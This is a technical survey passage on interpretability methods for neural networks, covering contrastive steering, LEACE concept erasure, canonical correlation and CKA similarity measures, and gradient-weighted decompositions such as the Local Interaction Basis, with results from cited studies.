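This measure uses the same two matrices as LDA, but it is not simply the reciprocal of LDA's ratio. It inverts C_between, so it includes within-class scatter only along directions in which the class means differ. For two classes, it is half the ratio of within-class to between-class variance along δ. In the LDA example it equals 1.3, which suggests little collapse, even though the discriminant separates the classes well.

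### A ratio of gradients

A and B can also be computed from gradients, which give the rate at which an output changes as each activation changes. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues, 2026) applies the ratio to gradients in ShellFlow, a model with about three million parameters that generates particle collisions like those at the Large Hadron Collider. Some collisions produce a Z boson that decays into two muons, whose combined mass is then close to 91 GeV. The training data did not label these pairs, but the model learned to reproduce the peak at that mass. The researchers wanted a direction that would move the Z peak without affecting other muon pairs.

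For each pair they computed the gradient of the logarithm of the mass with respect to the two muons' activations. They scaled the gradients to length one because otherwise a few pairs dominated the result. Averaging each gradient's product with its own transpose gave a matrix A for pairs near the Z mass and a matrix B for the rest. They then maximised

vᵀAv / vᵀ(A + B)v,

known as the Fukunaga–Koontz criterion. It selects the same directions as the ratio of A to B but always lies between 0 and 1, because it equals λ/(1 + λ). In the two-axis example its values are 0.5 and 0.8. After whitening with A + B, the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, and each pair of eigenvalues adds up to one.

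Adding the leading direction to the muons' activations moved the fitted Z mass between 62 and 131 GeV, depending on the steering strength, and the gradients predicted each shift to within 5 percent. At moderate strengths, the number of pairs per bin below 60 GeV changed by less than 4 percent on average. A random direction of equal length barely moved the peak. Removing the selected direction widened the peak by about 18 percent, compared with 1 to 4 percent for random directions, so the model appears to use that direction. Steering also widened the peak, so the control was imperfect. Difference-of-means and probe directions computed from activations had changed the spectrum in ways that made no physical sense.

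A high ratio does not guarantee a large effect. In ShellFlow's last block, the criterion averaged 0.93, slightly more than the 0.91 in the block the researchers steered, but the predicted shift in mass was more than 4,000 times smaller.

### Contrastive PCA and steering

Contrastive PCA, which Abid, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the ratio with a difference. It takes the leading eigenvectors of A − rB, where A is the covariance matrix of a target dataset and B is that of a background dataset. This is an ordinary symmetric eigenproblem, so the eigenvectors are perpendicular and B does not have to be invertible.

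The drawback is that r has to be chosen. Setting r to zero gives PCA on A, while a very large r gives the directions with the least background variance, almost regardless of A. If r equals the largest ratio λ₁, the two methods have the same leading eigenvector, because vᵀ(A − λ₁B)v is zero for that direction and never positive for any other. In the two-axis example, λ₁ is 4, and A − 4B has diagonal entries of −30 and 0. At other values of r the two methods can disagree, as they do in this example at r = 0.5.

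Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, adapted this idea to remove unwanted variation from steering vectors. If the texts that express a concept also tend to share a topic, the difference of means includes the topic, and steering adds both. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), starts with prompts for several concepts and averages each prompt's activations over its tokens. It then measures everything from the grand mean, the average of all the class means. For class c, with covariance C_c and a mean displaced from the grand mean by δ_c, the scatter matrix is

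S_c = C_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ.

For a target concept t, CCS computes

A_t = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other classes).

CCS projects δ_t onto the subspace spanned by the k leading eigenvectors of A_t to get the steering vector. It therefore solves the difference form, an ordinary eigenproblem, although its aim resembles LDA's. Because S_c includes the displacement of the mean, CCS penalises a direction if another class varies along it or has a mean far from the centre along it.

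CCS scored higher than all six other activation-based methods in each of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the benchmarks were AxBench, the Big Five personality traits, basic emotions and TruthfulQA. On AxBench, CCS scored 75 to 151 percent higher than the difference of means and 48 to 70 percent higher than the best of the other six methods. Written instructions worked better than CCS on AxBench, scoring 0.97 against 0.78 in Llama and 1.03 against 0.84 in Gemma, out of a maximum of 2, but CCS did better on the other three benchmarks.

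Part of this lead comes from tuning, because Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept, while most competing methods had no comparable settings. With k = 32 and r = 1 throughout, CCS still came first among the activation-based methods in 10 of the 12 combinations, but its AxBench scores fell to 0.61 in Llama and 0.70 in Gemma. A language model judged the responses, which is a possible weakness, but 23 human raters who did not know which method had produced each response ranked five of the methods in the same order.

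Xenos and colleagues tested the projection's effect more directly by planting a topic in the training data. For ten AxBench concepts, they built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 percent of its examples from a single topic. They then compared CCS with the unprojected displacement δ_t.

| Method | Loss of AxBench score under skew | Score under skew | Cosine with topic direction |
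|---|---|---|---|
| Unprojected displacement | 46% | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| CCS | 12% | 0.543 | 0.071 |

An oracle that used topic labels to delete the topic direction scored 0.583, so CCS recovered most of the loss without using them. The projection also raised AxBench scores in the main experiments, by 0.28 to 0.36 when applied to the plain difference of means.

The method should work only if the unwanted variation also appears in the other classes. If a topic occurs only in the target's texts, its direction has high target scatter and low background scatter, and the projection will keep it. The choice of other classes therefore matters as much as r. There need not be many of them, since adding five to ten other concepts to the background gave most of the benefit on AxBench.

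### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Whitening can also help to remove a concept from activations. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if all of the concept's classes have the same mean activation. Equal means are enough because, by convexity, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least as large as its loss at the class mean. If the means coincide, the classifier's output there is the same for every class, so constantly guessing that output does at least as well.

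Many edits make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit (with a constant shift allowed) that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. It centres and whitens the activations, finds the component that lies in the directions correlated with the labels, converts this component back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. With two classes there is only one such direction, and the edit simplifies to

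x ← x − δ · δᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀC⁻¹δ),

where μ is the overall mean and C is the full covariance matrix. C⁻¹δ points the same way as the discriminant C_within⁻¹δ. LEACE thus measures the concept along the discriminant and subtracts it along the difference of means, in line with the separate roles of the two directions in detection and steering.

The usual ablation uses δ both to measure the component it removes and to subtract it. This also makes the means equal, but it changes the activations more than LEACE does. In the LDA example, the mean squared change is 4.5 for the ablation and 2.25 for LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are the same when the activations are centred and white, since C is then the identity.

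The size of an edit affects the conclusions researchers draw from it. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. They fitted the edits one layer at a time because each edit changes what later layers receive. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size had no visible effect. An older method that does not correct for correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, so using it alone would have exaggerated the model's dependence on parts of speech.

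Deleting the discriminant does not erase a concept. In the LDA example, removing the component along (0.5, 4) still leaves a gap between the class means 83 percent as long as δ. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, observed the same problem in BERT, a text model, and HuBERT, a speech model. They trained linear classifiers on the part of each activation inside an estimated concept subspace and on the part outside it, using separate data to estimate the subspace, train the classifiers and test them. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the second column is the accuracy from always guessing the most common class.

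| Concept | Most common class | Whole activation | Inside, LDA | Inside, LEACE | Outside, LDA | Outside, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (BERT) | 53.5 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 58.6 |
| Profession (BERT) | 30.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 30.0 |
| Speech sound (HuBERT) | 7.8 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 86.0 | 29.6 |
| Speaker (HuBERT) | 2.7 | 79.9 | 48.8 | 48.9 | 63.6 | 54.4 |

LDA and LEACE give almost identical accuracy inside their subspaces, as expected from the algebra, because both measure the concept along the same directions. Outside those subspaces, LDA leaves gender almost perfectly decodable, while LEACE removes most of the gender information.

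LEACE does not reduce accuracy to the baseline for three of the four concepts, because it equalises the means only in the data used to fit it. Accuracy stays furthest above the baseline for speakers, since Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from 40 people and tested it on 40 others. When they fitted LEACE to the same data as the classifier, accuracy outside the subspace fell to the baseline of 2.7 percent. When they fitted it to 1,172 other speakers, accuracy fell to about 40 percent with a 40-dimensional subspace and to 7 percent with 500 dimensions.

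A concept can also remain detectable within subgroups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE equalises the class means over the whole dataset but not within each category of another task. For example, the average activations for men and women could match overall but still differ among nurses. This may explain a result from Belrose and colleagues, who erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the typical gap in accuracy between men and women within a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

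Classes with equal means can also differ in the shape of their distributions. If one class always scores 0 and the other scores −2 or 2 equally often, both means are 0, but a classifier that uses the square of the score separates the classes perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that even a linear score can rank classes with equal means well. If one class scores 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, while the other always scores 0, both means are 0 but the AUROC is 0.9. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

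## Canonical correlation for comparing layers, checkpoints and models

A generalised eigenproblem can also compare two sets of activations recorded from the same inputs, whether they come from two layers, two checkpoints of one model or two separate models. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each set so that the scores along the two directions are as strongly correlated as possible.

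### Why units do not match one to one

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, swaps two columns of the activation matrix but doesn't change the function the network computes. The order of the units after training depends on the random initial weights, so unit 5 in one network has no particular relation to unit 5 in another.

Networks differ in how they spread information over their units as well as in the order of those units, so pairing the most correlated units can't fully align them. De Varda and colleagues found only weak correlations between matched units. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, also note that units are hard to pair even when networks learn the same task. Subspaces are easier to compare. In *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (Sankaran,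 2021), individual features did not correspond from one training run to the next, but with enough training data they often spanned nearly the same subspace.

### CCA as an eigenproblem

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers, both already centred. Their rows must represent the same n inputs in the same order, but they can have different numbers of columns. Write C_XX and C_YY for the covariance matrices within each layer, and C_XY = XᵀY / n for the covariances between them. The correlation between the scores Xa and Yb is

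ρ = aᵀC_XY b / √(aᵀC_XX a · bᵀC_YY b).

The lengths of a and b don't affect ρ, so we can require both sets of scores to have variance 1. Maximising aᵀC_XY b under these two constraints gives

C_XY b = ρ C_XX a and C_YX a = ρ C_YY b.

Stacking a and b into one vector v turns this pair of equations into Av = ρBv, with the block matrices

A = [0, C_XY; C_YX, 0] and B = [C_XX, 0; 0, C_YY],

where the semicolon starts a new row of blocks. Each eigenvalue is a correlation. If (a, b) is a solution with eigenvalue ρ, then (a, −b) is a solution with eigenvalue −ρ, so researchers keep only the non-negative half.

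Whitening both layers gives a more convenient form. Morcos and colleagues substitute a = C_XX^(−1/2)u and b = C_YY^(−1/2)w, which reduces the problem to a singular value decomposition:

C_XX^(−1/2) C_XY C_YY^(−1/2) = UΛWᵀ.

The singular values are the canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, one for each unit of the smaller layer. The columns of U and W, converted back to the original coordinates, give the pairs of directions. Scores from different pairs are uncorrelated.

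Raghu and colleagues describe the same calculation geometrically. They treat each layer as the subspace spanned by the columns of its activation matrix. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between two layers' subspaces. An invertible linear map of a layer's activations changes the columns but not the subspace, so it leaves every canonical correlation unchanged.

### SVCCA and the order in which layers settle

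Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) reduces each layer to its leading principal components before applying CCA. Raghu and colleagues keep enough components to explain 99 percent of the variance, compute the canonical correlations between the two layers' component scores, and average these correlations into a single measure of similarity. The formula in their appendix applies the 99 percent threshold to the singular values, whereas later descriptions apply it to the variance. Because variance is proportional to the squared singular values, the variance threshold generally keeps fewer components.

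An example shows why PCA is needed before CCA. Suppose one layer has 50 dimensions, and two others have 200 dimensions each, of which 50 match the small layer perfectly. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one large layer and useful features in the other. CCA gives the same result when comparing the small layer with either large layer. If the noise has little variance, PCA removes it, leaving 50 directions in the noisy layer and 200 in the other.

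The earlier finding that 25 directions preserve nearly all the accuracy of a 512-unit layer came from SVCCA. Raghu and colleagues also used such directions to compress several consecutive layers, in one case to 35 percent of their original size, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

To study how networks learn, they compared every layer at many points in training with every layer of the finished network. In a convolutional network and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, layers closer to the input reached their final form first, apart from the very top layers. Morcos and colleagues found the same order in recurrent language models, which process a text one step at a time. Because CCA ignores invertible linear maps, a layer can look settled while its weights are still changing, as long as its activations span the same subspace.

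This finding led Raghu and colleagues to freeze layers one by one during training, starting nearest the input, which saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images. They also correlated the layers of an ImageNet classifier with its output score for a single class. The correlation rose in earlier layers for fire engines than for dog breeds, and breeds that look alike had almost identical curves.

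### A Fourier shortcut for convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and each filter's output forms a channel. With 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, the layer has 65,536 units, and its covariance matrix has about 4.3 billion entries. When researchers compare the same layer in two copies of a network, they can treat every position as a separate row of the data matrix, which leaves only 64 columns. This doesn't work for two different layers, because their positions don't naturally correspond.

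Raghu and colleagues instead take the discrete Fourier transform of each channel, which rewrites its grid of values as a sum of waves. Suppose the dataset contains every shifted copy of every image, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge, and the layers also wrap around at the edges. The covariance between two positions then depends only on the offset between them. As in the earlier example of rows on a ring, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are then waves, so waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated.

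Only values at the same frequency can still covary across channels. The covariance matrix therefore splits into 1,024 blocks of 64 by 64, with about 4.2 million entries. The transform works like a rotation, so it does not change the canonical correlations. Real datasets don't contain every shift, but the transformed covariance of a channel in an ImageNet network was still approximately diagonal. Applying CCA to whole networks instead of single layers requires a different kind of solver.

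### Projection-weighted CCA

SVCCA's average weights every retained direction equally, but Morcos and colleagues suspected that many of these directions were noise. When they compared a layer during training with its final state, many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had stabilised early stayed stable, while the 100 least stable kept changing.

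Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), replaces the plain average with

Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ|.

Here hᵢ is the unit-length vector of scores along the i-th canonical direction of X, and xⱼ is column j of X. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the units' activity. In a test on artificial data with a known shared part, adding more noise dimensions sharply lowered the plain average but barely affected the weighted one. The effect on SVCCA was in between. A drawback of PWCCA is that swapping X and Y can change the result, because the weights come from only one of the two layers.

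Morcos and colleagues then trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with one fixed set of random labels, which a network can only memorise. In early layers, all pairs of networks were about equally similar. In later layers, networks trained on true labels were much more alike than networks trained on random labels. The memorising networks differed from one another as much as from the networks trained on true labels, even though all five had learned the same random labels.

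Wider networks were also more alike than narrow ones. Across pairs of networks, CCA distance (one minus the weighted average), computed only from training images, had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy. Morcos and colleagues suggest that the distance could predict accuracy without validation data. But width varied along with both quantities, so the correlation may mainly reflect that wider networks are more alike and more accurate. It isn't evidence that the distance can rank networks of equal width.

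A further experiment compared 200 networks with the same architecture but different learning rates. Clustering them by CCA distance gave five groups, which almost perfectly matched those that earlier work had found by measuring how well networks tolerate the deletion of units.

### The objection to full invariance

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a similarity measure should change under some invertible linear maps, even though the next layer's weights can undo any such map.

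Their theorem concerns layers with at least as many units as there are inputs. The columns of such a layer can span the whole n-dimensional space of possible scores. If the columns of two layers both span it, an invertible map turns one layer into the other, so a measure unaffected by such maps must give both the same similarity to any third layer. CCA then finds perfect correlations whatever the networks have learned. The convolutional layer with 65,536 units would have more units than inputs even with all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. SVCCA can avoid the problem by keeping fewer directions than there are inputs, but small samples inflate canonical correlations well before the number of directions reaches the number of inputs.

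Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of a direction is informative. In linear models, gradient descent learns fastest along the leading eigenvectors of the input covariance, so training depends on scale. Networks trained from different starting weights also have similar large principal components. CCA discards scale, so it can give the same score to two networks that share only their largest components as to two that share only their smallest.

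They therefore want a measure that is unchanged by rotation and uniform rescaling but changes when some directions are stretched more than others. Rotations, which include reorderings of the units, preserve all distances between inputs.

### Linear CKA and the directions it emphasises

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar the inputs are to one another in each layer. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs in one layer, and YYᵀ holds the same for the other. Multiplying these two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives ‖YᵀX‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Dividing by the matching quantities for each layer alone gives linear CKA:

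CKA = ‖C_XY‖² / (‖C_XX‖ ‖C_YY‖).

The result lies between 0 and 1, and computing it requires no matrix inverse. Other kernels replace the dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs, but Kornblith and colleagues found that they usually gave similar results.

The eigenvectors show how CKA differs from CCA. Let λᵢ and μⱼ be the eigenvalues of C_XX and C_YY, and let uᵢ and wⱼ be the lists of scores on the corresponding principal components, scaled to length one. The mean squared canonical correlation is

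Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·wⱼ)² / d,

where d is the number of units in the smaller layer, while

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·wⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² · Σμⱼ²).

Both formulas add up the overlaps between principal components, but CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of both components. If the two layers have the same spectrum, a shared component with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much.

For example, let p, q and r be uncorrelated signals with variance 1. In one pair of networks, the layers hold (3p, q) and (3p, r), so they share the high-variance signal. In another pair, they hold (3q, p) and (3r, p), so they share the low-variance signal.

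| Shared signal | Mean canonical correlation | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| High variance | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Low variance | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The emphasis is also strong for realistic spectra. If two layers with 768 units both have a power-law exponent of 1, share their first ten principal components exactly and have nothing else in common, their CKA is 0.94. A high CKA can therefore reflect directions that matter little for a task, such as the leading directions that Li and colleagues deleted with almost no effect.

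Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten copies of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. It was 99.3 percent of the time with linear CKA, 45.4 percent with linear regression, at most 15.1 percent with SVCCA and 11.1 percent with PWCCA, which is close to guessing. In transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did much better than chance, and one version of CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA. CKA's large advantage may therefore not extend to transformers.

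They also used CKA to find redundant layers. When they made the convolutional network eight times as deep, more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one, and the accuracy of classifiers trained on successive layers stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### Tests against behaviour

Matching layers by depth tests only one property of a measure. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) argues that a good measure should respond to changes that affect behaviour and ignore changes that do not. Besides CKA and PWCCA, it tests the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the squared distance that remains after rotating one set of activations as close as possible to the other. If each matrix is first scaled so that its squared entries sum to 1, this distance lies between 0 and 2. In the example above, it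 is 0.2 when the networks share the high-variance signal and 1.8 when they share the low-variance one. Procrustes weights shared directions roughly by variance, while CKA weights them by variance squared.

Ding and colleagues compared copies of BERT trained from different starting weights. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer of its own network. Kornblith and colleagues' transformer result is compatible with this, because they looked for each layer's best match only within the other network. Under CKA, layer 7 of one copy was closer to layer 7 of another copy than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Under Procrustes, the same was true only for layers of its own network that were at least four or five layers away.

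They then deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the measured change exceeded the typical difference between two copies. They also trained a sentiment classifier on the remaining components, a task where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. PWCCA detected the change after about 55 percent of components were gone, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 75 percent. Procrustes detected it after about 85 percent were gone, when accuracy was 70 percent, and CKA after 97 percent were gone, when accuracy was 63 percent.

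To make the comparison more systematic, they computed rank correlations between each measure and differences in accuracy. The table gives the average correlations for language models.

| What varies between models | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted components and starting weights | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
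| Fine-tuning run | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA did best when the main difference was depth, and PWCCA did best when small components mattered. Procrustes was close to the best measure in most rows. Models fine-tuned with different random seeds performed similarly on ordinary text but very differently on misleading sentence pairs, and PWCCA tracked those differences best. The usual assumption that a measure should ignore the random seed may therefore not always hold. The low values in the last two rows show that no measure reliably predicts every kind of behaviour.

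*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark, reached a similar conclusion after running 24 similarity measures through six tests with 14 architectures for images, text and graphs. Two tests compared similarity with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three checked whether a measure could recognise models that were trained on randomised labels, trained on altered inputs, or reliant on planted shortcuts. The last checked whether a measure reflected the distance between layers.

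Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which checks whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks, did best for images. CCA-based measures were generally weaker than those based on alignment, pairwise similarities or neighbours. But results for individual models varied widely. For BERT on film reviews, CKA correlated at 0.48 with differences in predictions but at −0.06 with differences in accuracy. Apart from the layer test, the benchmark covers only last-layer activations, so the rankings may not hold for middle layers.

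Researchers still use these tests to evaluate new measures. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which compares networks across several layers at once, used both benchmarks because results depend heavily on the task.

### Changing CKA without changing the output

CKA can also be low for two networks that do the same thing. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copy a centred set of activations and move some of its points a distance c in one direction. A fraction f of the points, no more than half, stays in place. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

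f/(1 − f) × ‖m‖²/s × √PR,

where m is the mean of the points that stayed, s is the average squared length of all the original points and PR is the participation ratio. The reason is that the shift eventually dominates the variance of the copy, while the original has no matching direction.

The same formula covers a single outlier, because after centring, moving one point is equivalent to moving all the others. With 10,000 inputs, a point of average length and a participation ratio of 25, the limit is about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 points keep their positions relative to one another. If both networks share an extreme point, their CKA can instead be close to 1 regardless of the other points, as in the image networks whose similarity maps contained large blocks.

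Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and moved a group of points away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell almost to zero, yet one linear classifier still labelled both sets with over 90 percent accuracy. Moving a single point also reduced CKA sharply, but only at distances in the thousands.

They then trained a network to change its CKA map, the table of similarities between all its layers, while keeping its outputs the same. Making all the layers look similar reduced accuracy only from 85.9 to 85.5 percent, and making them look dissimilar reduced it to 85.4 percent. They also produced maps in the shape of a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy of at least 85.3 percent. In the network whose layers all looked similar, training had displaced a group of images from one class, much as the theorem suggests.

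Massive activations give language models extreme points without any manipulation, so the outlier result matters whenever a comparison includes the first token. Most researchers don't train networks to manipulate CKA, though, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes that alter CKA may be rare in practice.

High similarity can also mislead. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of three networks, one trained on true labels, one trained on random labels and one untrained, although their filters looked very different. This is probably because early layers preserve much of the structure of the input images, which were the same for all three networks.

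### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on language models uses CKA mostly to locate differences between models. For *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained 254-million-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of text, some after a short period of training on formal logic or other symbolic data. They computed CKA from the final token of 15,000 texts, which avoids the first token's extreme activations. The model that began with logic differed most from the text-only model in layers 4 to 9, while models that began with other symbolic data stayed closer to the text-only model. The logic model averaged 87.4 percent on 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3 for the text-only model, but CKA can't establish whether the difference in their layers caused the gain.

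SVCCA is a natural choice for translating activations from one model to another because it looks for linear combinations that correspond. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reduced the activations of text-embedding models to 64 or 128 principal components, fitted CCA on one set of texts and evaluated it on another. Correlations between the models were consistently high. As a control, the study shuffled one model's rows to measure how much correlation the method finds when the inputs no longer correspond. These correlations do not measure how well the discarded components correspond.

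CCA also extends to more than two sets of activations. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a subspace that many layers of a model share. For each layer, let P be the matrix that projects any list of scores onto the subspace spanned by the layer's columns. The leading eigenvectors of the sum of these matrices are the score patterns that the layers come closest to sharing. With 30 layers, a pattern present in all of them has an eigenvalue of 30. The study shuffled rows to decide how many eigenvectors exceed chance. The limit on width applies here too. If a layer has as many independent columns as there are inputs, P is the identity and carries no information about the layer.

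Studies compute and summarise canonical correlations differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) mainly reports the first canonical correlation, which can be high even if two models share only one direction. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) sums Fisher-transformed correlations instead of averaging the untransformed ones. The transformation stretches values near 1, so a correlation of 0.99 counts nearly five times as much as one of 0.5, and the sum also grows with the number of directions. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) applies SVCCA to the weights of sparse autoencoders, where the rows are learned features instead of inputs, so the result depends on first pairing the features correctly.

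Comparing layers with two measures helps show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of measure. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examined models after attempts to make them forget part of their training data, comparing each layer with the same layer of a retrained reference model. SVCCA and CKA gave a similar pattern across layers. According to the paper, CKA has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing networks with different starting weights.

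### Which measure suits which question

CCA is most useful for testing whether two layers contain the same linearly recoverable information. It needs many more inputs than retained directions, and testing the fit on held-out inputs guards against chance correlations. The full list of canonical correlations is more informative than the average, since an average of 0.5 could mean that half the directions match perfectly or all of them match moderately.

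Linear CKA is a better choice for finding corresponding layers or comparing the broad arrangement of inputs, especially for language models. It needs fewer inputs than CCA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found it stable with 10,000 images, and Nguyen and colleagues developed a version that works on small batches, so the full activation matrices don't have to fit in memory. Linear CKA is sensitive to outliers, so researchers should repeat the calculation without extreme tokens or images.

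CKA detects changes in low-variance directions poorly, including those that fine-tuning may introduce. Procrustes distance and PWCCA did better in Ding and colleagues' tests of such changes. All of these scores need a reference point, since a CKA of 0.8 has no fixed meaning by itself. A good one is the score between two copies of a model trained from different starting weights, which Ding and colleagues used.

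None of these measures can establish that two models behave alike, because they compare only activations, not how later layers use them. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that two models can have an SVCCA similarity of 1 while a measure based on how training would update their output layers is 0. Model stitching tests the use of activations more directly by connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a small trained layer, and measuring how well the combination performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that stitching results can differ considerably from CKA results, and describes them as easier to interpret.

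## Decompositions weighted by a direction's effect on the output

Like CCA and CKA, PCA describes activations without regard to how later layers use them. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with variances 9 and 1, and the output is twice the second unit's activation. PCA ranks the first unit highest, with 90 percent of the variance, although changing it does not affect the output.

### A second matrix from gradients

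Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. In the example it is (0, 2) for every input. In a real network it differs from input to input, so researchers average its product with its own transpose:

M = average of ggᵀ.

For a direction v of length one, vᵀMv is the average squared rate at which the output changes along v. M alone can also mislead, for example if the layer has a third unit with an outgoing weight of 5 but a variance of only 0.01.

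| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Squared gradient | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Product | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |

Unit 1 ranks first by PCA and unit 3 ranks first by gradient. Unit 2 ranks first by the product of the two measures, which is the variance each unit contributes to the output.

When units are correlated, researchers can whiten the activations first. The gradient with respect to the whitened coordinates is C^(1/2)g, so the matrix to decompose is C^(1/2)MC^(1/2). If w is one of its eigenvectors, then v = C^(1/2)w solves

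Mv = λC⁻¹v,

which is a generalised eigenproblem with C⁻¹ in the place of B. Here vᵀC⁻¹v measures how unusual a step along v would be in the data. The leading solution is therefore the step with the largest average effect among all steps that are equally unusual.

### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies this idea to a whole network. For each layer, it treats the activations of the next layer as the output. The calculation works backwards:

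1. In the last layer, centre the activations and rotate them onto their principal components.
2. In the layer before, whiten the activations and drop directions with almost no variance.
3. For each input, compute the Jacobian J. This is a table of gradients with one row for each direction found in the following layer and one column for each whitened coordinate.
4. Average JᵀJ over the inputs and find the eigenvectors.
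5. Drop eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero, and multiply the scores on each of the others by the square root of its eigenvalue.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each earlier layer.

In the three-unit example, this procedure drops unit 1 and puts unit 2 first. The scaling in step 5 passes importance back to the previous layer, because directions with larger scores also have larger gradients there.

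The method, LIB for short, is also meant to find directions that each interact with only a few directions in the next layer. The singular vectors of a single linear map do this perfectly, since each input direction affects only one output direction. Bushnaq and colleagues have no proof that the average over many inputs gives the sparsest interactions, so they tested it. They estimated the strength of every connection from gradients, removed connections starting with the weakest, and counted how many the network needed to perform almost as well as before.

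The first test used five copies of a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. The researchers checked the first 25 directions between the attention layer and the MLP in each copy for ones that received input but affected nothing later. They found 14 with PCA and 3 with LIB. LIB also needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five copies, but across the MLP in only three. LIB's directions were easier to interpret than PCA's in only one copy, where PCA did unusually badly.

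Results were clearer for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, where LIB needed fewer connections in every layer of all five copies. It also isolated the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction per layer, while PCA spread it over several. In the last layer, this direction alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.932, close to the 0.946 of the network's own output. When Bushnaq and colleagues set each image's score along this direction to the average for its true group, accuracy over the ten classes rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. The intervention supplied part of the correct answer, but it could raise accuracy only because later layers use the direction.

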